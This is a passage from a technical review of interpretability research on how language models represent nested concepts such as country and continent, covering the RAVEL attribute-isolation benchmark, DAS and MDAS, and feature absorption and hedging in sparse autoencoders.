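The theory also fits less well inside the network. In the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the match with the predicted axes was still better than chance but much weaker than for token vectors, possibly because context changes the geometry. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the similarities between about 300 words across 23 open models. These similarities matched much more closely between models than between the models and word2vec or GloVe, another set of word vectors based on co-occurrence, and the gap widened in later layers. Scrambling the contexts reduced the match between models. The paper didn't study hierarchies, but its results suggest that co-occurrence alone is unlikely to explain the geometry of the layers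 where researchers usually edit attributes.

### Whether later layers use the geometry

These measurements don't show whether a model uses the right angles between a parent's vector and the differences among its children's vectors. At the final layer, the token vectors determine the next-word odds by definition. In earlier layers, a parent's vector could be perpendicular to those differences even if no later layer reads the parent along that vector. Settling this requires intervening on the geometry at one layer and checking whether later layers respond as the layered view predicts.

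Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, show that later layers can respond to angles of this kind. They worked with 32 scales, such as beautiful to ugly and soft to hard, in Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They moved a word such as "piano" towards "beautiful" by changing its activation partway through the network, then asked the model whether it associated the word more with "soft" or "hard". The answers shifted on the other scales too, and they shifted more when the cosine between the two scales' directions was greater. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

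These scales are associated, but one doesn't entail another, since a beautiful thing can be hard. A test of the layered view would need a parent category and its children. Researchers could change "bird" to "fish" in a middle layer, using a step perpendicular to the "animal" vector, and ask the model whether the creature is an animal. They could then repeat the edit with a step of the same length that points partly against that vector. If later layers read "animal" along the vector, the tilted step should make the model less likely to answer yes, and the perpendicular step should make no difference. If neither step affects the answer, the model must be getting "animal" from somewhere else, and the right angle may be only a by-product of which words occur together.

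Such a test would also need a definition of right angles for the middle layers, where whitening doesn't apply. It would need reliable edits too, and Sakata and colleagues' edits along parent directions usually failed. When edits fail that often, it is hard to tell whether an unchanged answer confirms the geometry or only shows that the edit failed.

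## Can a trained model's country and continent be separated, and at what cost?

Edits along measured directions often fail, so they can't show whether a model's country and continent are separable. Researchers can instead train the edit, by searching for a part of the activation where a change alters the country and nothing else, then testing it on cities left out of the search. Huang and colleagues did this with Llama2-7B when they introduced *RAVEL*. They largely separated continent from the other attributes, but the edits then changed the intended attribute less often.

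### How *RAVEL* scores an edit

The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes each. A laureate, for example, has a field, an award year, a birth year, a country of birth and a gender. Some prompts, such as "Paris is in the continent of", are meant to be completed with an attribute. Others, taken from Wikipedia, only mention the city, laureate or object.

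Huang and colleagues kept 800 cities and 90 prompt templates on which Llama2-7B answered 97.1% of questions correctly. In their harder test, they trained methods on half of the cities, tuned the settings on a quarter and tested them on the rest, so a method couldn't succeed by memorising cities. A second test used familiar cities in new prompts.

Each trial is an interchange intervention with a base city, a source city and an attribute to edit. Suppose these are Paris, Tokyo and country. After the swap, the model answers a question about Paris. If the question is about the country, the expected answer is "Japan". If it is about any other attribute, the expected answer is still the one for Paris. This gives two scores for the country edit:

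- Cause is the share of country questions that the model answers with the source city's country.
- Iso, short for isolation, is the share of other questions that it answers with the base city's value, averaged over the other five attributes.

The overall score is the average of Iso and Cause. An edit that does nothing would score nearly 100 on Iso and nearly 0 on Cause, for an average of about 50. An edit that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would also average about 50, so a method has to score clearly above 50 to show any separation. Huang and colleagues warn that "two attributes might not be fully disentanglable" in a given model, so a perfect score on both may be impossible.

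### When isolation asks for an impossible city

The Iso score rewards an impossible combination of country and continent whenever a country swap crosses continents. If the source city is Tokyo, a model that changes its continent answer to "Asia" gets a lower score, even though Japan is in Asia.

Only cross-branch edits test whether continent can be isolated from country, and the benchmark always counts the consistent answer to those edits as wrong. Sibling edits don't have this problem, but they can't show whether the edit left the continent unchanged.

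Continent edits are worse, because every one that changes the continent and preserves the country earns full marks for a city that can't exist.

The effect on the country's Iso score is limited because continent is only one of the five attributes averaged. If two-thirds of the country swaps cross continents, as in the three-country world, an edit that changes the continent to match the new country but is otherwise perfect would lose 2/3 × 1/5 of the Iso score, or about 13 points. It could lose more on time zone, because most of the expected answers, such as "Asia/Shanghai", begin with the continent.

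### Training a subspace to carry one attribute

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the part to replace by trial and error. To find a country subspace, a researcher would

1. choose a layer and take the activation at the last token of the city's name;
2. start with a set of random directions, all perpendicular to one another;
3. swap the part of the activation along those directions between two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo;
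4. measure how much probability the model then gives to "Japan" as Paris's country;
5. adjust the directions to raise that probability, and repeat with other pairs of cities.

Only the directions change during training, while the language model stays fixed. For the Paris and Tokyo pair, the quantity that DAS tries to reduce is

L_DAS = −log P("Japan" when asked for the country).

This loss does not penalize DAS for including other attributes in the subspace. If the part it swaps also contains Tokyo's continent, language and latitude, the model still answers "Japan" and the loss is just as low.

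Huang and colleagues therefore developed a multi-task version, MDAS, which also trains on the answers that should stay the same:

L_MDAS = L_DAS − ⅕ [log P("Europe" when asked for the continent) + log P("French" when asked for the language) + …],

with similar terms for the time zone, latitude and longitude. MDAS thus searches for directions that make the model answer as if Paris were a Japanese city in Europe. If it finds some, they show that such an edit is possible, but the model needn't have kept the two attributes apart for any purpose of its own.

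### What isolation costs

The table gives the results for unseen cities, in percent. The last column is the drop in Cause from DAS to MDAS, in percentage points.

| Attribute edited | DAS Iso | DAS Cause | MDAS Iso | MDAS Cause | Loss in Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 30.1 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 65.6 | 18.2 |
| Continent | 67.3 | 86.4 | 92.1 | 69.2 | 17.2 |
| Language | 36.3 | 74.0 | 86.4 | 51.7 | 22.3 |
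| Latitude | 52.7 | 63.2 | 91.4 | 47.6 | 15.6 |
| Longitude | 50.3 | 56.6 | 93.1 | 46.0 | 10.6 |
| Time zone | 71.0 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 | 11.6 |

For country, MDAS raised Iso by 52.6 points and lowered Cause by 18.2. The average of the two scores rose from 57 to 74, which is an improvement by the benchmark's standard. But the edit now failed about a third of the time, up from about a sixth, so it was worse for someone who wanted to change the country reliably.

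Requiring attributes to be isolated seems to lower their Cause scores whether or not one attribute determines another, so country's 18.2-point loss may not all come from separating it from continent. Cause fell for every attribute, including latitude and longitude, which are only weakly related. Latitude lost a quarter of its original score, slightly more in proportion than country did. A Nobel laureate's field doesn't determine any of the other attributes, but its Cause score still fell by 14.7 points, from 72.7 to 58.0.

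The low Iso score for DAS also reflects more than entailment. Each of the other five attributes contributes up to 20 points to the country's Iso score. If the country edit had always changed the continent, language and time zone but never the latitude or longitude, Iso would have been 40. It was 30.1, so at least about a quarter of the latitude and longitude answers must also have been wrong. The subspace therefore contained information about Tokyo beyond its country and the attributes that follow from it.

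The cost is much larger for the verbs. Each of the benchmark's 986 verbs has a unique past tense and a unique third-person singular form, so each form determines the other. If a verb's past tense is "kicked", its singular form must be "kicks". An isolated edit would have to change one form to that of another verb and leave the other form unchanged.

On unseen verbs, DAS scored 92.0 on Cause and 11.9 on Iso for past tense, while MDAS scored 1.2 and 88.4. For the singular form, Cause fell from 85.8 with DAS to 2.5 with MDAS. MDAS achieved isolation almost entirely by no longer changing anything, and its average over all verb attributes was slightly worse than that of DAS. Even on familiar verbs in new prompts, MDAS scored only 17.3 on Cause for past tense and 24.3 for the singular form.

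This is probably because the model builds both forms from the same stem. At the edited layer, it may represent only the verb, with no separate past tense to replace, and only later produce the form the prompt requires. Country and continent share less. A city's continent doesn't determine which of that continent's countries it is in, so at least part of the country information can vary while the continent stays the same.

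### Why continent separated and language did not

Huang and colleagues found that editing any city attribute with DAS also tended to change the continent and the time zone. With MDAS, these side effects became small. The continent edits give the clearest evidence that country and continent can be separated. Their Iso score was 92.1, so the five other attributes lost 7.9 points on average. Even if all of those errors were in the country, the model still gave the right country at least 60% of the time (100 − 5 × 7.9 = 60.5).

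Country and language stayed entangled under MDAS, as did latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble with the same pairs, although they were trained on different objectives. Logical entailment does not seem to explain the difficulty. A city's country determines its continent, yet that pair was not among the hardest to separate. Country and language were harder, even though a French-speaking city in Germany is possible.

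The amount of information that two attributes share may explain this better than the logical relation between them. Continent has six possible values, so a city's country and continent can share at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The benchmark has 158 countries and 159 languages, so country and language could share up to 7.3 bits. They actually share less, because many countries have languages such as English and Spanish in common, but a city's language usually narrows down its country far more than its continent does. Representing country and language together should therefore help a model predict text.

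Shared information doesn't explain why latitude and longitude are hard to separate, since they are only weakly related. The model may use much of the same computation to produce any coordinate, so editing one would disturb the other. How hard it is to separate two attributes therefore seems to depend at least on whether one entails the other, how well they predict each other, and how the model produces its answers.

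### What the views make of the result

MDAS provides the strongest support for the independence view. Without seeing the test cities, the method found a subspace where an edit often changes the continent but preserves the country. Country and continent features must share information, but in Llama2-7B they can be adjusted separately at least some of the time.

The layered view predicts a particular kind of failure. In the earlier four-dimensional example, France was (2, 0, 1, 0), Germany (2, 0, −1, 0) and Japan (0, 2, 0, 1). Replacing only the country's own part, so that the continent stays in place, has these results:

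- Swapping in Germany's part gives (2, 0, −1, 0), which is exactly the vector for Germany.
- Swapping in Japan's part gives (2, 0, 0, 1), which has a reading of 4 for France, 4 for Germany and only 1 for Japan.

The model would then name a European country, so the edit would fail. Larger country parts could reverse this, but on the layered view, isolation should generally lower the Cause score only slightly for sibling edits and much more for cross-branch edits. Huang and colleagues report a single Cause score over all pairs of cities. Splitting it by whether the two cities share a continent would test this prediction with the existing data. If the 18.2-point loss came mostly from pairs such as Paris and Tokyo, that would be much better evidence than the average that entailment causes the loss.

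On the rule view, the model works out the continent from the country, so an edit before that step should change both, and an edit after it should be able to change the country alone. Huang and colleagues found that the MDAS country subspace changed the country fairly reliably from layer 8 onwards, but its Iso score rose from about 50% at layer 8 to about 80% at layer 16. A rule that runs somewhere between those layers would produce this pattern, but so would a general separation of all the attributes, because the score also includes the language, time zone and coordinates. Measuring the continent alone at each layer, using only cross-branch swaps, could help to distinguish the two.

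An edit that changes the country but not the continent doesn't refute the rule view. MDAS might have found directions that affect only the final step of naming the country, and the model could still use other directions to work out the continent. MDAS's training would favour leaving those other directions unchanged. DAS edits tend to change the continent, but this doesn't confirm the rule view either, since the DAS subspace may have included a stored continent.

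### Edited states that no city produces

An interchange intervention replaces part of the model's activation for Paris with the corresponding part from Tokyo. The model computes the Tokyo part in normal use, but it may never produce that part together with the rest of the Paris activation.

In the layered example, the swap with Germany produces a real city's vector. The isolated swap with Japan produces (2, 0, 0, 1), which is 1.4 units from France and 2.8 units from Japan, and matches no country. Separate country and continent features would lead to a similar problem, because no real city combines the values Japan and Europe.

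Each trial also contains only one question, so the model answers "Japan" in one run and "Europe" in another and never has to reconcile the two. Good scores on both questions show that the answers can depend on different parts of the activation, but not that the model can reason about a Japanese city in Europe, for example by explaining how it came to exist or which laws apply there.

Language models process text about impossible or fictional places, so the edited state might resemble one that such text produces. Researchers could check this by running the model on a story in which Japan annexes Paris, recording the activation when "Paris" appears again, and comparing it with the activation after an MDAS edit. If the two were similar and led to similar answers, the edit would have produced a state that the model also reaches without editing. If they were far apart, a high Iso score would mostly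 show how the later layers respond to an unfamiliar input.

### Later tests kept the same scoring

Several later projects have reused the city data, mostly to compare methods. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, used it in one of eight tests of sparse autoencoders. They kept three of the city attributes, country, continent and language, and trained a mask to select which latents to swap. Their example is an edit that changes a model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. For reference, they also trained a combination of MDAS and a mask, which scored 0.87 out of 1. The test also covers Nobel laureates, so this score doesn't measure country and continent alone.

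Karvonen and colleagues average the cause and isolation scores as before, and describe the test as measuring whether "independent concepts" have their own latents. The same benchmark's account of absorption gives India and Asia as an example of one concept that implies another. They also drop three attributes, which makes the conflict more serious. Only two attributes besides country remain, so continent makes up half of the country's isolation score instead of a fifth. If two-thirds of swaps crossed continents, a country edit that also updated the continent but was otherwise perfect would score at most 0.83 overall.

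*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, states the assumption formally. Its causal model has separate variables for a city's country, continent and language, each of which gets its value from the text, with no arrow from country to continent. Changing the country variable may alter the answer only when the question is about the country. A high score is therefore evidence that the network behaves as if it looked up each attribute separately, and a network that inferred the continent from the country would score lower.

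Half of the questions in this test are about the edited attribute and half are about the others, so the score for an edit that does nothing is again about 50. The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last row comes from a 2025 competition that used the same test.

| What the researchers swap | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
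| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Selected autoencoder latents | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| DAS subspace | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |

DAS does better than the autoencoder here, as it did in the original tests. Mueller and colleagues take the results as evidence that methods can separate the attributes. Country has the lowest score with every trained method. This may be because country has many more possible values than continent, which makes it harder to change correctly. It could also be because changing the country affects the other two attributes most, and the scoring counts each of those effects as an error.

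Suppose a country edit worked perfectly, and the continent and language always followed. The model would get all the country questions right, which make up half the test. If the remaining questions were split evenly between the other two attributes and a third of the swaps stayed within a continent, it would also get a third of the continent questions right. Its score would be 50 + 25/3, or about 58. DAS has the same average, so its score could reflect an imperfect separation, a consistent change in all three attributes, or some of each. Separate scores for sibling and cross-branch swaps would also help distinguish these explanations.

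In the competition reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), one team improved on DAS by passing the features through a non-linear function during training, and a version with a small additional network did about equally well. But a flexible enough method can find almost any attribute, even one the model doesn't represent. Arad and colleagues therefore want more controls before anyone treats these features as variables the model uses.

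The same concern applies to the largest improvement on cities. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to design each edit to Llama3-8B. Given a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's activations for both texts, this network selects which tokens to swap and along which 128 dimensions. On cities, MDAS scored 55.8 on Cause and 77.9 on Iso, while HyperDAS scored 70.8 and 93.9. Since both scores rose together, part of the loss in Cause under MDAS must come from the limits of that method rather than from the model, unless the second network is adding something of its own.

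Sun and colleagues guarded against this by hiding the part of the prompt that shows which attribute the question is about from the second network. If the network could see it, it could leave the activation alone whenever that attribute wasn't the one to edit, and so get an excellent Iso score without separating anything. Even so, for city names of three tokens, the network usually took information from the last token of the source city and inserted it at the second-to-last token of the base city. This would be odd if it had simply found where the model stores the country. A version that had to treat both cities alike scored 76.9 on Cause and 90.9 on Iso, so the improvement doesn't depend on this mismatch.

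Neither these four projects nor *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which searched for a language subspace, changed what counts as a correct answer for attributes that entail one another. Benchmarks for editing a model's factual knowledge, by contrast, often require entailed facts to change. As methods get better at meeting the isolation requirement, they also get better at making a model place a French city in Asia, and a higher score becomes weaker evidence of how the model relates the two attributes without edits.

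## Why sparse features leave gaps in broader concepts

The methods that came closest to separating country from continent learned from labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders use no labels and are trained only to reconstruct each activation from a few active latents. When one concept entails another, this sparsity can leave gaps in the broader one. For example, a latent that seems to represent "Europe" because it fires for cities across the continent may never fire for cities in France.

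### From one broad latent to several narrow ones

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads an activation x and gives each latent i a strength zᵢ, which is zero for most latents. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results. In the standard version, training makes this sum as small as possible:

|x − Σ zᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets its weight. The directions usually have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

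Researchers choose the number of latents, which affects how broad each latent is. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described feature splitting, in which one broad latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a latent for mathematics might split into one for algebra and one for geometry.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed words and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, to measure how well latents identified words starting with either form of the letter. Using both latents scored about 0.08 higher than using the better one alone, while each further latent added less than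 0.01.

This kind of splitting does little harm, since anyone who wants the broader concept can combine the two latents. The broad latent can also disappear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent splitting into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. If the broad latent survives but has gaps, the gaps are harder to notice.

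### Why a gap lowers the cost

Suppose that, as in the layered view, France's activation is the sum of a Europe direction p and a direction c of its own. Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. An autoencoder can rebuild p + c exactly in two ways:

- A Europe latent along p and a second latent along c both fire with strength 1. The L1 cost is 2, with two active latents.
- A single France latent points along the sum. The sum has length √2, so this latent fires with strength 1.41. The L1 cost is 1.41, with one active latent.

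Both codes have zero reconstruction error, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, which uses a single latent. Park and colleagues recommended the other code.

The sparser code works only if the Europe latent stays off for France, because otherwise the reconstruction would include the Europe direction twice. The encoder can keep it off by taking the dot product of the activation with p − c. This gives 1 − 1 = 0 for France. Germany has its own direction instead of c, so the result is 1 and the Europe latent fires. The latent therefore fires for European countries except France. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the France latent has absorbed the Europe direction.

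Training can reach this state gradually. If the France latent takes over a fraction δ of the Europe direction and the Europe latent supplies the rest, the cost is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²).

This falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so every small step towards absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove the same for a version in which the France direction can grow longer, where the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

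However often France occurs, giving it its own latent reduces the number of active latents needed to represent it. The same is true of any other European country, so the Europe latent activates only for countries without their own latents. The gaps would look arbitrary to someone who didn't know which countries those were, and a larger dictionary should have more gaps. If every European country had its own latent, the Europe latent would no longer be needed, as with punctuation.

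Absorption is possible because the continent adds no information once the country is known. It also requires the layered geometry, because if a network stored only countries, with no direction shared by the European ones, there would be no parent direction to absorb. Finding absorption in a trained model is therefore some evidence that the children's activations contain the parent's direction.

### Words that start with S

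A word determines its first letter, so "short" is a child of "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then searched each autoencoder for the latent whose encoder best matched the probe. The autoencoders came from the public Gemma Scope collection and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. No autoencoder had latents that identified first letters as well as the probes did.

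One latent at layer 3 looked like a detector for S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

Switching off the "short" latent made the model much less likely to answer "S", and no other latent had a comparable effect. Chanin and colleagues then removed the S component from the latent's direction and switched off what remained. This had almost no effect on the answer.

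The second result favours the layered view for this layer. If the layers after layer 3 computed the first letter from the word's identity, the rest of the "short" latent should have mattered. The model apparently used the S direction that was already present, although a rule at an earlier layer could have produced that direction.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues followed these steps for each letter:

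1. Find the letter's main latent, and add others if they raise the F1 score by more than 0.03, which allows for ordinary splitting.
2. Collect the words for which the probe is right but none of the main latents fires.
3. Estimate how much switching off each active latent would lower the score of the correct letter relative to the other letters.
4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly along the probe and leads the next latent by a wide margin.

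The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe got right. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in sparser autoencoders and, as expected from the calculation above, in those with larger dictionaries. It showed no clear pattern by layer. They also found absorption in autoencoders they trained on two other small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

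Changing the sparsity didn't solve the problem. In very sparse autoencoders, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while in denser ones they missed fewer words but fired on more of the wrong words.

These rates are probably underestimates, because the method doesn't count cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17. By then the model has copied the letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so changing the latents at the word no longer affects the answer.

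### A small example with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues also built artificial data from four perpendicular directions. The first was active in 25% of examples and each of the others in 5%, independently of one another. An autoencoder with four latents recovered all four directions.

They then let the second feature be active only when the first was, but still in 5% of examples. The second latent now pointed along the sum of the two features, and the first latent switched off whenever the second feature was present. The other two latents still matched their features. Since the second feature was as common as before, its dependence on the first must have caused the absorption.

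Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied between examples, its latent still fired alongside the child's if the parent had its typical strength, but at 0.22 instead of 1. If the parent was weaker than usual, its latent didn't fire. The child's latent has a fixed direction, so it can't adjust the amounts of parent and child separately, and the parent's latent adds the missing amount of the parent.

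A parent's latent can also weaken when the child doesn't strictly entail the parent. In another variant, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. A strong regularity with exceptions, such as "people in France speak French", could therefore weaken a latent.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in some autoencoders that have no L1 penalty and instead keep a fixed number of latents active. When one latent represents both the parent and child features, another is free to reduce the error elsewhere.

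### Measuring how much the parent's latent misses

Karvonen and colleagues adapted the first-letter test for *SAEBench*. Instead of counting words on which the main latents are silent, they measure what share of the letter's direction comes from other latents:

absorption score = A / (A + M).

M is how much the main latents contribute to the probe's direction, and A is how much other latents contribute. In the example of partial absorption, the parent's latent supplied 0.22 of the parent direction. The child's latent fired at 1.27 and supplied about 0.78, so the score would be 0.78. The original method would count no absorption because the parent's latent was still active.

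The new measure works at every layer because it doesn't require switching latents off, but it doesn't check whether the model uses the absorbed direction. With the default settings, any other latent that points even slightly along the probe counts towards A. About half of all unrelated latents would point that way by chance, so part of the score may be coincidence.

The main trends still agree with the earlier study. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in all seven designs tested, though only slightly in one that trains nested dictionaries. Absorption was less severe when more latents were active. Chance overlaps are unlikely to explain that improvement, since they would become more common with more active latents.

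The absorption score diagnoses one specific failure, so a low score doesn't show that an autoencoder is good overall. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) leaves absorption out of its audit of *SAEBench*'s quality measures for that reason. Spelling is also an unusual hierarchy, with thousands of children for each parent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts in GPT-2, an older small model.

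### When the dictionary is too small

A smaller dictionary may reduce absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that it causes a different problem. When a dictionary has room for only one of two related features, its latent mixes them.

In the simplest example, the autoencoder has one latent. The parent is active in 25% of examples, and the child is active in a fifth of those. A latent that points only along the parent leaves an average squared error of 0.05. Adding the child's direction at about a quarter of the parent's weight reduces the error to 0.038. The trained latent had this mixture in both its encoder and its decoder. If the parent were Europe and the child France, the reconstruction of every other European country would contain a little of France.

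A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help here. The child never appears without the parent, so mixing the child into the parent's latent doesn't make that latent fire more often. Hedging also occurs between features that are correlated without one requiring the other. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
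| Latents in the dictionary | One for the parent and one for the child | One for the two together |
| Cause | Pressure to use fewer or weaker latents | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| Effect on the parent's latent | It stays off, or fires weakly, for some children | Its direction includes part of a child's |
| Gets worse when the dictionary | Grows | Shrinks |
| Required relation | Entailment, or something close to it | Any correlation |

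Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by training autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, adding 64 latents to each, and continuing training. If an old latent had included a missing feature's direction, it should lose that direction once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected by chance. Hedging was much greater in autoencoders with 4,096 or fewer latents than in larger ones. It declined with size but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tested.

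When a single latent was added to one autoencoder, it came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. Of the existing latents, the one that lost the most of the new latent's direction represented "rel", a piece of code that web pages use to link style sheets and other files. The two concepts are roughly child and parent, with "rel" as the parent. Changing the size of the dictionary would therefore replace one distortion of the parent's latent with another.

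### A boundary at which the children disappear

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied a different choice. In their model, several children of one parent are active at once, as might happen in a passage about France, Germany and Italy. Each child is the parent direction plus α times a direction of its own, so a larger α means that siblings differ more. The penalty λ is now a fixed charge for each active latent, whatever its strength. With k active children, the autoencoder could use

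- one latent for each child, which rebuilds the activation exactly and costs λk; or
- one latent for the parent, which loses the differences between the children and costs λ + α²k.

The two codes have equal loss when λ = α²k/(k − 1). For three children and α = 0.5, this happens at λ = 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375, where both losses are 1.125. At a penalty of 0.3, the child latents give the lower loss (0.90 against 1.05), but at 0.5 the parent latent does (1.25 against 1.50). Above λ = 0.375, the code with the lowest loss records that the passage is about Europe but not which countries it mentions.

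Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although it is almost the opposite of what happens in the first-letter experiments. There, the children's latents remain and the parent's develops gaps, whereas here the parent's latent remains and the children's disappear. They distinguish the two senses and acknowledge that their theorem doesn't predict gaps of the first-letter kind. The theorem also doesn't apply to a city in a single country. When only one child is active, replacing its latent with the parent's makes the representation no sparser and leaves an error, so the parent's latent never becomes the better choice.

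Each child latent in this model contains the whole parent direction, so this is already absorption in the first-letter sense. A code that separates parent from child needs one latent for the parent and one for each child's difference from it. This code also reconstructs the activation exactly, but its penalty is λ(k + 1), always λ more than the penalty for the child latents. Codes with a parent latent and only some of the differences never have the lowest loss either. The separate representation recommended under the layered view is therefore not optimal on either side of the boundary.

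The evidence for the boundary in language models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues first registered a prediction about 50 families of words in Pythia-160m, another small open model. They predicted that one latent would less often be the strongest for every word in families with a higher boundary. They expected a correlation of −0.6 or lower but found +0.41, which they traced to differences in family size.

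They then developed a second measure that compares how well the autoencoder's directions match the parent and the children. They fixed this measure before testing it on new families, and obtained correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. These strong correlations provide little evidence about the k/(k − 1) part of the formula, because the researchers used family size in place of the number of active children and then statistically controlled for family size, which leaves only α to vary. The correlations therefore mainly show that the measure depends on how much the siblings differ.

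Zhang and colleagues also dismiss hedging as an explanation because the encoder and decoder directions nearly coincide, with a median cosine of 0.94. But hedging changes both directions in the same way, so their similarity doesn't rule it out.

### An experiment that found no merged features

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether autoencoders recover or merge nested features in much more crowded artificial data. In a merge, a latent would point along a combination of two features, as the France latent does in the example above. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with an average of up to eight active at a time. The share of features in parent–child pairs ranged from none to all.

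There were no merges in 200 autoencoders, or in a further 3,300 trained with a more usual method. This doesn't show that nested features are safe from absorption, because a latent can't absorb a parent unless it represents the child, and none of the autoencoders recovered the full set of features. In the first 200, only 0.4% of the features had a latent that closely matched them. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, but they used far too many active latents, most of which matched no feature.

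Recovery also failed when no features were nested, so nesting can't have been the main obstacle. Training one group for twice as long made almost no difference. Nested children were also much rarer than other features, appearing in 1 example in 1,024 rather than 1 in 32, so any effect of nesting is hard to separate from the effect of rarity.

Plascencia cites a proof that, with two nested features, the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child. The experiment doesn't contradict this, but it shows that the best dictionary in a small theoretical case may not be what training finds in a larger one. The four-feature example may not carry over to larger cases either, since on average fewer than one feature was active at a time. Evidence for absorption in language models has to come from tests on language models, such as the first-letter experiments.

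### Is absorption an error?

These gaps are clearly a problem for anyone who uses a latent as a detector. If a safety team uses a latent for deception to monitor a model, and the dictionary also has a latent for one particular kind of deception, the general latent may stay off for that kind. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, so they don't see the texts where it should have fired but didn't.

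Edits may be unreliable for the same reason. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter the model gave by switching one letter's latent off and another's on. This worked better on average with the smaller dictionaries, but the effect varied widely between words. Some changed completely, while others didn't change at all. Absorption could produce this pattern, though the researchers didn't test whether it was the cause.

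The autoencoder still retains all the information. The France latent fires at 1.41, and its direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the Europe direction, so it contributes 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1 unit of Europe. For Germany, the Europe latent contributes the same amount. Adding up every latent's contribution along the Europe direction gives the correct value for both countries. In the four-feature example, the parent's latent kept the correct decoder direction even though it no longer fired in every case, so one could find the direction without labels.

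Absorption might even be useful. It gives the parent's encoder a negative component along the child's direction and adds the parent's direction to the child's decoder. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this asymmetry to discover which concepts entail others, although it could have other causes.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give another reason not to call the gap an error. They define a concept as a set of inputs, so "Europe except France" is as much a concept as "Europe", although people have no single word for it. They also allow several latents to represent one concept together, but only when all of them have to fire. To recover "Europe", it must be enough for either the Europe latent or the France latent to fire, so their results don't show that it can be recovered.

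The defence based on recovery also has a weakness, because adding up contributions along the Europe direction is nearly the same as applying a linear probe to the original activation. In a large dictionary, many unrelated latents overlap slightly with that direction, so the sum includes interference that the encoder was supposed to filter out. The interpretation of each latent as one concept still fails, and that interpretation is a large part of why people use sparse autoencoders.

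How much absorption matters for monitoring depends on whether researchers can recover the parent for children that nobody has labelled. They could take the decoder direction of the Europe latent, or learn a weighted sum of latents from cities outside France, and test it on French cities. If it detected them about as well as a probe trained on the same cities, with no more false alarms, the gap would be an inconvenience. If it needed labelled French examples, a deception monitor would still miss the kinds of deception that nobody had thought to label.

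Whether absorption misdescribes the network depends on what later layers use. It probably does for first letters, because the model relied on the S direction even for "short". The autoencoder assigned that direction to a different latent, which hid the reliance. A similar test for continents would remove the Europe component from the France latent and ask the model which continent Paris is in. If this harmed the answer as much as switching off the Europe latent does for a German city, the model would be using one Europe direction for both, and the gap would be an error in the description. If the answer didn't change, the model might be working out the continent from the country, and a Europe latent that ignores France would omit nothing the model needs for that answer.

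## Do dictionaries with built-in parents and children solve the problem?

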